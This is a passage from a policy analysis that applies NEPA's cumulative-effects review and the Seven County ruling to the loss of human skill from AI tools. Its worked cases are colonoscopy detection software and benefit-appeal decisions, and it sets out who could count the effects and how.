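The first results in the lower courts favour the agencies. Paterson reports that in September 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that *Seven County* had overridden the circuit's 2017 ruling in *Sabal Trail*. That ruling had required the federal energy regulator to study the emissions from burning the gas that a new pipeline would carry. In October, in *Eagle County, Colorado v. Surface Transportation Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit sent the railway case back to the Board but left the approval in place. Both decisions came from one court and concerned fossil fuels, so they don't settle how other judges would treat a series of small permits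 in one wetland.

### Was the Court right to narrow the review?

Supporters of the decision think that judges had turned a duty to write a report into a way of blocking projects. Dobkin (2025), in *NEPA Narrowed*, argues that litigation gradually made reviews broader and more complex, and so slower and more expensive. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that some lower courts enforced the procedure so strictly that it often stopped projects. The scale of the work lends some support to these complaints. NEPA applies to more than 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). Before Congress set page and time limits in 2023, the average full statement was more than 600 pages long and took four to five years. Kranz and Perls, who are more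 critical of the decision, acknowledge that the courts' added requirements also frustrated people trying to build environmentally useful projects.

The frustration has a good argument behind it. An agency that must study everything its decision might lead to can never be sure it has finished, and an opponent can usually find one more consequence to sue over. Another year of modelling refineries in Louisiana would not have given the Board the power to regulate them.

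The majority also assumed that other agencies would review the wells and refineries. Kranz and Perls point out that the majority gave no evidence for this and did not consider that more projects may escape review as Congress and the agencies narrow the Act. Even if every project got its own review, as in the marsh example, nobody would necessarily add the reviews together.

Paterson, who teaches environmental planning at the University of Texas, makes a more basic criticism. An agency used to ask whether it could foresee a harm, but now it can ask whether it regulates the activity that causes it. In *Robertson*, the Supreme Court had treated finding out about damage as separate from having the power to prevent it, and Paterson thinks *Seven County* merged the two. The law has long forbidden agencies to split one project into pieces so that each looks harmless. Paterson uses the term "jurisdictional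 segmentation" for the same kind of splitting when it results from the boundaries between agencies.

Paterson's main example is Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline that would have carried up to 830,000 barrels of oil a day from Canada. The U.S. State Department, which had to approve the border crossing, estimated in 2014 that extracting, refining and burning the oil would produce greenhouse gases equivalent to at least 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In 2018 a federal court ordered the department to study Keystone XL's emissions together with those of another pipeline. Under *Seven County*, the department would have had to report only the much smaller emissions from building and running Keystone XL, because it does not regulate Canadian oil fields, refineries or drivers.

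The pipeline itself would have added less than the full 147 million tonnes, since some of the oil might have travelled by rail without it. The State Department studied that possibility too, and the answer mattered a great deal to anyone deciding whether to approve the pipeline. An agency can still do such a study, but opponents can no longer easily force it to.

If the Methow Valley ski resort were proposed today, the Forest Service might lawfully treat the private development around it as separate projects. The county, which could regulate that development, might then not learn about the threat to the deer until the houses were built. Paterson's criticism is therefore strongest when one body can identify the harm and a different body can prevent it.

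### A hospital in the Board's position

A hospital controls its own software, staff and trainees, but not what other hospitals do. If a law required it to assess an AI tool, its lawyers could use the majority's reasoning to argue that every other hospital's purchase is a separate project that someone else started. No current AI assessment duty would prevent that argument. A benefits office could make the same argument about the office in the next town.

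Sotomayor's test would lead to a different result. The Board could not reject a railway because of the freight it would carry, but a hospital can usually delay a purchase or reserve some unaided work for trainees, for any reason. It might well do so if it learned that most other hospitals had stopped training specialists. The best reason to require this information is that it could change the hospital's decision. A benefits office that had to install a ministry's software would have no such choice, so a study of other offices could not change whether it installed the software.

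This still leaves open what a hospital should report about its own contribution. Imagine 100 hospitals that share a training scheme for specialists. Trainees rotate through the hospitals where doctors still work without a certain AI tool, and the scheme needs at least 41 of these to give everyone enough practice. The scheme fails when the 60th hospital adopts the tool, because only 40 are left without it. Adoption continues until 90 hospitals have the tool.

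An assessor could judge each hospital's part in this in three ways:

| Method | 10th adopter | 60th adopter | 90th adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-action comparison: what happens if this hospital alone does not adopt? | No effect, because 89 others adopt and training fails anyway | No effect, for the same reason | No effect, for the same reason |
| Last-adopter test: did this adoption cross the limit? | No effect | The whole failure | No effect, because training has already failed |
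| Equal-share rule: what is this hospital's part of the combined effect? | One ninetieth | One ninetieth | One ninetieth |

In the no-action comparison, each hospital weighs a future with 90 adopters against one with 89, because the others will probably adopt the tool anyway. All 90 can honestly report that they made no difference, although together they ended the training. The method is sound, but a single hospital is too small a unit for it. An assessor who compared a future in which all 90 adopt the tool with one in which none do would find the failure at once.

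The last-adopter test does detect the failure, but it assigns responsibility to one hospital for what 60 did. It also gives a hospital that is unsure about the tool a reason to buy it early, while it can still be among the first 59. And the test depends on knowing exactly where the limit lies. If the limit were equally likely to be any number from 41 to 80, the 60th adopter would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of being the one that crossed it, and could correctly conclude in its assessment that it would probably do no harm.

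An equal-share rule is more useful for deciding who pays. To restart the training, 31 of the 90 hospitals would have to go back to working unaided. If this cost each of them €90,000 a year, the total would be €2.79 million, or €31,000 for each adopter. A small hospital might object to paying as much as a large one, and an authority could answer by basing the shares on how many training cases each hospital had removed. The 10th hospital might object that it adopted when there was plenty of room. That objection is harder to answer, though the hospital did use up room that a later one could have had.

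The equal-share rule is less useful before the training fails, because there is no harm yet to divide. When the 10th hospital adopts the tool, an assessor can say only that ten of the 59 available places are taken. That would still be a valuable warning, but no hospital could work it out from its own records.

### Who could do the counting?

There are four plausible candidates, and each would see a different part of the problem.

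| Assessor | What it could do | What it would know | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital or office | Delay a purchase, or keep unaided work for trainees | Its own tools, staff and cases | Other organisations, and chatbots on its staff's phones |
| The supplier of the AI | Change the product for all its customers at once | How those customers use it | Rival products, and what people can do without any of them |
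| A professional or sector regulator | Set conditions for training and for staying in practice | Trainee numbers, examination results and perhaps caseloads | Work done outside the profession or sector it regulates |
| A national body | Assess a whole sector before most of it has adopted AI | Whatever the law lets it collect | Local shortages, and uses too small for its categories |

#### Hospitals and offices

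The organisation that uses the AI is the obvious choice to assess its own staff, but it is poorly placed to do the same for other organisations. If each of the 100 hospitals had to ask the other 99 what they were doing, they would make 9,900 enquiries in total, whereas they could give a central body the same information in 100 reports. Hospitals that compete for patients might also refuse to answer one another.

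An organisation can also avoid an assessment by splitting up what it buys. If the law covered only tools that handle more than 10,000 cases a year, a benefits office could buy five separate programs for identity, income, housing costs, medical evidence and appeals. If each handled 8,000 cases a year, the office would have automated 40,000 tasks a year without an assessment.

In environmental law, a court or agency may test for this kind of splitting by asking whether each part of a project has "independent utility", meaning roughly that it would be worth doing by itself, as half a bridge would not be. Kranz and Perls worry that *Seven County* blurs the line between a project that is separate and one that an agency has split to make its effects look smaller. The test would help even less with AI, because a program that checks incomes is useful without one that checks identity, so it would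 pass.

A law on AI could instead base its trigger on the skill at risk. The office would count together all the tools it had installed in, say, the past three years that did part of a caseworker's job, including its contractors' tools. The fifth program would then count as 40,000 cases rather than 8,000, which would remove the easiest way around the rule.

#### Suppliers

A supplier could easily count its own customers and change its product quickly, but it could not count other suppliers' customers. If five companies each supplied 18 of the 90 hospitals, each would count at most 18 adopters, far below the limit of 59. Even a supplier with the whole market would not know how many trainees the hospitals needed. A supplier would also have a reason to prefer a study that found no harm.

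Suppliers would be more useful as a source of data. A regulator could use their figures to check what the hospitals had reported, without asking any supplier to judge the effect on training.

#### Regulators

A regulator that oversees the training of doctors is better placed to count these effects than a hospital or a supplier, because it can also act on the result. It can find out how many hospitals still offer unaided practice, and it might require such practice of any hospital that wants approval to take trainees. It could act when the 50th hospital adopts AI, before the 60th does.

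A professional body run by doctors would have its own bias, though. It may want to protect doctors' work, and could describe a harmless change as a loss of skill. It should therefore publish its tests and let outsiders, including patients and software companies, challenge them.

Other occupations have no equivalent of a medical regulator. The caseworkers who decide benefit claims may have no licensing body, and the ministry that oversees them may also want to cut costs by automating their work. A medical regulator would also miss losses of skill that span several professions. If doctors, nurses and social workers all stopped assessing whether a patient could safely live alone, each profession might assume that another still knew how.

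#### A national body

A national body could fill these gaps by assessing a whole sector at once, as agencies do in a programmatic assessment. It could compare a future in which 59 hospitals adopt the tool with one in which 90 do, and publish the comparison before the tenth hospital signed a contract. Of the candidates, only this body could make the no-action comparison for the whole group, which is the level at which that comparison works.

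Such an assessment could go out of date quickly. Under the 2023 amendments to NEPA, an agency may rely on a programmatic document for five years without reviewing it. An agency that completed an assessment of AI in hospitals in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, could have relied on it until December 2026. A rule for AI would need a much shorter period, or a requirement to reopen the assessment when adoption passed a stated level.

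A national total could also hide a regional shortage. If the 41 hospitals that still offered unaided practice were all in one half of the country, trainees in the other half might have nowhere to get it. The national body would need regional figures, and somebody in each region who could act on them.

CEQ's rules lasted for more than four decades, but they depended on a president's order and were gone within three months of a later president revoking it. Lawmakers who wanted a lasting count of AI's effects would therefore have to put the duty to count, and the power to demand data, into a statute, which a legislature could also repeal but usually not as quickly.

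#### Dividing the work

No single candidate can do the whole job, so it makes sense to divide it. Hospitals would report their own use of AI, and suppliers would provide figures to check those reports. The medical regulator would publish the running total and test whether trainees were still learning enough. A national body would do the same for occupations without a regulator and look for losses that crossed professions. This division of work is what Nelson means by coordination, and it would need a law naming who must do each part.

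The arrangement would also address much of the Supreme Court's complaint about delay, because no hospital would have to investigate the others. The 55th hospital to consider the tool could look up the total and see that, after its own purchase, only four more hospitals could buy it before the training scheme reached its limit. It would then have to explain, perhaps in a single page, how it planned to keep its trainees in practice.

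## The eleven steps applied to colonoscopy and to benefit appeals

Finding growths during a colonoscopy is one of the easiest kinds of human judgment to assess. Doctors already measure it with the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find a precancerous growth. Professional bodies publish minimum rates, and a hospital can record when its detection software is on. Judgment in welfare benefit appeals is much harder to assess because there is no agreed measure of a sound decision.

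Applying CEQ's eleven steps to both cases shows where the procedure works and where it fails. The hospitals, the benefits agency and their caseloads are fictional, but the detection rates, minimum standards and estimates of cancers prevented are real.

### Colonoscopy: what to study

A hypothetical region has ten hospitals, each performing 1,000 screening and follow-up colonoscopies a year. Six already use detection software, though each still performs 100 examinations a year without it. Doctors in the US health system for veterans reported similarly heavy use. A seventh hospital now wants to buy the software.

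Step 1, choosing the issue and the goal, is fairly easy. The assessor wants to know whether the region's doctors can still find adenomas without software. Doctors need that skill to work when the software fails, to teach trainees and to judge whether the software is any good.

For step 2, CEQ advises widening the area until the resource is no longer significantly affected or the people concerned no longer care about the effects. One hospital is too small because trainees rotate and doctors change jobs, but the region they move within is about right. For step 3, the period should start a year before the first hospital bought the software and run until today's trainees are teaching others, perhaps 15 years later.

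Step 4 covers the other factors that affect detection, some of which increase it. *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy* (Schoenfeld, 2024) summarises new American standards that raised the target for average inspection time in a normal examination from six minutes to eight, partly because trials showed that slower inspection finds more adenomas. If the region's doctors slowed down in the year the software arrived, their unaided detection rate might stay level even if they had become worse at spotting growths at any given speed. The assessor therefore needs inspection times as well as detection rates.

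### Thresholds and baselines

The published minimum rates apply to different groups of patients:

| Standard | Patients | Minimum detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Aged 45 or over, examined for screening, follow-up or diagnosis | 35% |
| United States | Examined after a positive screening test | Over 50% |
| Europe | Unselected patients | 25% |
| Czech screening programme | Preventive examinations, by centre | 25% overall, 30% for men, 20% for women |

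The 35 per cent standard leaves out incomplete examinations and patients under surveillance for inflammatory bowel disease. It was still the American benchmark in February 2026, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *Expert weighs in on ADR-A as a colonoscopy quality metric*.

Schoenfeld's exclusions do not mention AI-aided examinations, so a doctor could meet the standard solely because of the software. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 38 per cent of 900 aided examinations and 20 per cent of 100 unaided ones. The combined rate is 36.2 per cent, which meets the standard. An assessor would have to apply the standard to the unaided examinations alone.

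It is also unclear whether these minimums mark a point where risk changes sharply or a standard chosen along a steady slope. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, a 2026 review, describes two large studies of "interval" cancers, which appear after a colonoscopy and before the next one is due. In one, patients whose doctors had detection rates below 20 per cent faced 10 to 12 times the risk of other patients, which looks like a cliff, as in the marsh example. In the other, risk was 3 per cent lower for each additional percentage point of detection, which looks more like a slope. If the risk does fall steadily, any minimum is a standard that people have chosen, and they could reasonably choose a different one. *Adenoma detection rate by colonoscopy in real-world population-based studies* adds that a lack of pooled data from everyday practice limits support for the European minimum.

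The minimums also apply to doctors or centres rather than to a region. If the region has 50 doctors who perform colonoscopies, its health authority would have to decide how many must meet the minimums without software. Thirty might be enough to keep urgent examinations going during a long software failure, but the authority cannot learn from a study how long a failure the region should prepare for.

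The assessor can already report the main stress on the skill, the loss of practice. The seventh hospital's purchase would cut the region's unaided examinations from 4,600 a year to 3,700. If the last three hospitals followed, only 1,000 would remain. Step 5 also calls for the number of unaided examinations a doctor needs to stay competent, which nobody knows.

A national registry, such as the Czech Republic's, can provide the baseline. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* reports that 188 of the 204 centres checked in 2025 met the overall minimum for detection, 190 met the minimum for men and 178 met the minimum for women. Some of the registry's quality figures go back to 2006, well before hospitals began using this software, so an assessor with such records could see what doctors achieved when every examination was unaided.

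However, old and new figures may not be comparable. American rates used to count only screening examinations, so a hospital comparing its 2026 rate with its 2015 rate would first have to recalculate the older one. The mix of patients also affects the rate. In the first two phases of the Norwegian trial, Pedersen and colleagues recorded a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56 per cent of patients under surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer, and in 16 per cent of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If a tenth of a hospital's patients shifted from the first group to the second, its rate on that measure would fall by four percentage points without any doctor getting worse.

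### Did the software cause it?

The existing evidence is weakest for step 8. Sánchez reports that in the Polish study, exposure to AI was still associated with about 31 per cent lower odds of finding an adenoma after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they could adjust only for factors that had been recorded. The region could get better evidence if its four remaining hospitals adopted the software at different times, because the assessor could then compare early adopters with those still waiting.

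Looking at individual doctors would not help much. Between the first and last phases of the Norwegian trial, the detection rate rose for three of the six experienced doctors and fell for the other three. One doctor's rate fell from 36 to 28 per cent, and another's rose from 14 to 28. By chance alone, a doctor with a true rate of 35 per cent could easily record anything from 26 to 44 per cent over 100 unaided examinations. Pooling 1,000 examinations narrows that range to 32 to 38 per cent, which is enough to reveal a fall as large as the Polish one.

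CEQ's method covers beneficial effects as well as harmful ones, so the assessor should also look for gains in skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with the software to doctors who had trained without it, and found better quality measures in the first group's later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so it can't settle whether training with the software improves skill.

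### Patients helped and skill lost

To judge the size of the effect (step 9), the assessor has to compare the benefits of the software with the loss of skill. Figures for the benefits come from *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a position statement of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues. In randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients, doctors found adenomas in about 45 of every 100 patients with the software and 37 without it. A simulation estimated that using the software for 10,000 patients would lead to 11 fewer cancers, two fewer deaths and 635 more people needing follow-up colonoscopies over ten years. The estimate for cancers is very uncertain, ranging from 35 fewer to 17 more.

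Suppose all ten hospitals adopt the software, so that doctors perform 9,000 examinations a year with it and 1,000 without. The next table gives the change in the number of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma, under four assumptions.

| Assumption | 9,000 aided examinations | 1,000 unaided examinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial benefit holds and doctors lose no skill | +720 | 0 | +720 |
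| The trial benefit holds, but unaided detection falls by six points, as in Poland | +720 | −60 | +660 |
| The software adds nothing in routine use, and unaided detection falls by six points | 0 | −60 | −60 |
| Both aided and unaided rates change as they did in Poland | −279 | −60 | −339 |

The third row describes a serious possibility. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, cites a pooled analysis of non-randomised studies in which the software did not improve detection in everyday practice. The fourth row is probably too pessimistic, because the software may not have caused all of the fall in Poland.

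Whether the software works in routine use therefore matters far more to this year's patients than whether doctors lose skill. If the trials are right, the software's benefit is much larger than the harm from lost skill, even if doctors lose as much as they did in Poland. An assessor who reported only a six-point decline in unaided detection would badly mislead the region.

The same is true if the assessor counts cancers. If the simulation is right, each year of using the software would prevent about ten cancers over the following decade. If each point lost in detection raises the risk of interval cancer by 3 per cent, a six-point fall raises it by roughly 20 per cent. The simulation puts the ordinary risk of cancer after a colonoscopy at 34 per 10,000, so the fall would cause less than one more cancer among the 1,000 people examined without software. If the software failed for a whole year,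 the loss of skill would cause about seven more. These figures are rough, and the 3 per cent comes from comparing different doctors rather than from tracking the same doctors as their detection fell.

The sheet can't include a figure for one loss. If trainees never learn to find adenomas unaided, the region may eventually have nobody who can tell whether the software is missing something. The harm from that depends on future software and future failures, so an honest assessor would describe it in words instead of inventing a number.

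### Keeping doctors in practice

Step 10 is to propose alternatives. The simplest is to reserve some days for work without AI, which might give the ten hospitals their 1,000 unaided examinations. Based on the trial figures, however, using the software for those examinations too would find adenomas in 80 more patients a year and prevent about one cancer over the following decade, while sending about 64 more people for follow-up.

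Asking patients to accept this is easier to defend because the European society's panel recommended the software by only 13 votes to six and called its recommendation weak. Bretthauer and colleagues explain that a weak recommendation leaves the choice to patients and their doctors, depending on how they weigh a small chance of avoiding cancer against more follow-up. A hospital could explain this and invite patients to choose an unaided examination by a doctor whose recent unaided rate is above the minimum. Doctors could also do some of their unaided practice with patients who have symptoms, for whom the society makes no recommendation either way.

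Another option is to protect training lists, so that trainees work without software until they reach the minimum rate. Pedersen and colleagues would instead give trainees and early-career doctors priority for the software, because only the inexperienced doctors in their trial found more polyps with it. Their reasoning is sound for today's patients but doesn't address how trainees learn best. Mori and colleagues, by contrast, want anyone using AI to have basic competence in ordinary endoscopy first, but say there is too little evidence to recommend when trainees should start using it.

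Their curriculum, which the European society published in December 2025, is also the clearest current guidance on monitoring (step 11). It tells hospitals to track detection rates before, during and after they introduce AI. Of the experts who voted on this statement, 92 per cent supported it. Hospitals may consider withdrawing the software if they see unwanted effects, and may need a "washout" period without it to judge their doctors' ability fairly. The advice rests on expert opinion because there were no prospective studies, and it doesn't specify how large a fall in detection rates should lead a hospital to act.

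Monitoring also takes less work now. The US health system for veterans extracts quality figures automatically from its records, which Schoenfeld contrasts with its earlier, slow manual sampling. Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (September 2026) announced a tool that rates a colonoscopy from its video. If the tool works well on unaided examinations, it might detect doctors who have stopped looking carefully, whom a test on recorded cases would miss. The region would then be delegating part of the assessment to AI, so experienced doctors should check a sample of the tool's ratings.

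### Benefit appeals: trouble at the first step

Now suppose a benefits agency has 60 officials who decide 12,000 appeals a year from people refused a disability benefit. The agency wants software that reads each file and recommends a result, but an official would still sign every decision.

Step 1 is already difficult. A ministry might want officials to apply the rules consistently, while a claimants' group might care more about whether they listen and notice when someone's illness doesn't fit the form. These aims can conflict, so the agency has to choose between them, or decide how much weight to give each, before the assessor can measure anything.

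Steps 2 and 3 are more manageable. The agency recruits appeal officials from its caseworkers, and the officials learn from the advisers who argue against them, so the study should cover caseworkers and advisers too. The period is hard to choose if benefit rules change every few years, because an official's score on an old case would partly reflect how well they remember rules that no longer apply.

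The other contributors in step 4 include caseload targets, staff turnover, chatbots that claimants use to write their appeals, and software used by the office that first decides each claim. If that software prevents the obvious mistakes, mostly difficult cases will reach the appeal officials, who will make more errors even though their skills haven't declined.

There is no equivalent of the 35 per cent minimum for steps 5 and 6. The obvious candidate is the reversal rate, the share of refusals that officials overturn on appeal, but it can hide large differences. Here are two fictional offices that each hear 1,000 appeals:

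| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that were wrong | 200 | 300 |
| Wrong refusals that officials overturn | 180 | 150 |
| Correct refusals that officials overturn by mistake | 20 | 50 |
| Total overturned | 200 | 200 |

Both offices report a reversal rate of 20 per cent, but Office A catches nine in ten wrong refusals and Office B catches half. A real agency knows only the bottom row, because it would need to know the right answer in every case to fill in the other rows.

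The agency's closed files are one useful record for its baseline. Officials could decide 200 of those appeals again, using the rules of the time and without seeing the original result. The agency should do this before it installs the software, while its officials are still used to working without it.

### Three substitutes for a detection rate

An assessor could begin by having experienced reviewers read the written reasons for a sample of decisions and check whether the official dealt with the claimant's main evidence. This would catch officials who paste in standard paragraphs. But software can write a convincing explanation for almost any result, so good reasons may reveal little about how the official decided. The assessor could also ask some officials to explain their decisions aloud, without the software. This would be slower, but the explanations would be harder to fake.

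A second measure is how often officials disagree with the system. If they disagree in 3 per cent of cases, the software may be very good, or they may have stopped reading the files. To help find out which, the agency could plant wrong recommendations in closed files and check whether officials catch them. It couldn't do this in live appeals, because an official who missed one might leave a disabled person without money.

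The third and most promising measure is blind re-decision. Two officials decide the same sampled case separately, without seeing the software's recommendation or each other's result, and the assessor records how often they agree. Even this can mislead, because people who mostly give the same answer will often agree by chance. Suppose two officials each allow 30 per cent of appeals. If they decided at random, they would agree 58 per cent of the time:

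*(0.3 × 0.3) + (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.58*

If they agree in 80 per cent of cases, they have achieved 22 of the 42 percentage points available above chance, or 52 per cent. Five years later both have become stricter and allow only 10 per cent of appeals. They now agree in 90 per cent of cases, but chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, so they have achieved only 8 of the 18 points available, or 44 per cent. Their ability to pick out the same deserving cases has probably declined, even though they agree more often.

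Officials can also agree and be wrong. Those who have all worked with the same software may share its mistakes, which would make them agree more often. A paper file also leaves out the hearing, where an official might ask a question that changes the case.

Part of judgment is that a person answers for the decision, and none of these measures covers that part. A re-decided sample case has no consequences for anyone, so nobody has to answer for it. The agency could check whether a named official had time to read the file, had the authority to reject the recommendation, and could explain the result to the claimant. These are some of the conditions for responsibility, and the agency should require them in every case rather than report an average.

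The software's benefits are hard to weigh against its losses. Suppose it shortens the average wait by five months, and blind re-decision suggests that officials wrongly refuse 60 more people a year. The agency has saved 60,000 months of waiting in total, or 1,000 months for each additional person wrongly refused. In colonoscopy, the assessor could roughly convert both benefits and losses into numbers of cancers. Benefit appeals have no such common unit, and an assessor who invented one would be making a political decision.

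The exercise is still useful. CEQ told analysts to analyse what they could even when research was missing. The agency could introduce the software in a few randomly chosen teams first, have officials record their own view before seeing the recommendation, and repeat the blind re-decisions every year. It would learn whether its officials were changing, even if it couldn't measure exactly how good they were.

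### What an assessor could do now

Assessing colonoscopy requires little new information. A registry that doesn't already record whether the software was on could add one field for it, then report aided and unaided rates separately. Assessing benefit appeals requires both new data and decisions that an assessor has no authority to make.

| Step | Colonoscopy | Benefit appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Issue and goal | Possible now | Choice of values: consistency or attention to the individual |
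| 2. Area | Possible now | Possible now |
| 3. Period | Possible now | Possible now, with allowance for rule changes |
| 4. Other contributors | Possible now | New data on informal use of chatbots |
| 5. Capacity to withstand stress | New data on how much unaided practice doctors need | New data on how much unaided practice officials need |
| 6. Stresses and thresholds | Choice of values: how many doctors must pass unaided | Choice of values: how much error is acceptable |
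| 7. Baseline | Possible now where old records exist | New data from re-deciding closed files |
| 8. Cause | New data from staggered adoption | New data from a trial in randomly chosen teams |
| 9. Size of the effect | Possible now, as a wide range | New data on errors, and a choice of values between errors and delay |
| 10. Alternatives | Choice of values: how many missed adenomas to accept for practice | Possible now: officials record their own view first |
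| 11. Monitoring | Possible now | Possible now for agreement between officials, but not for accuracy |
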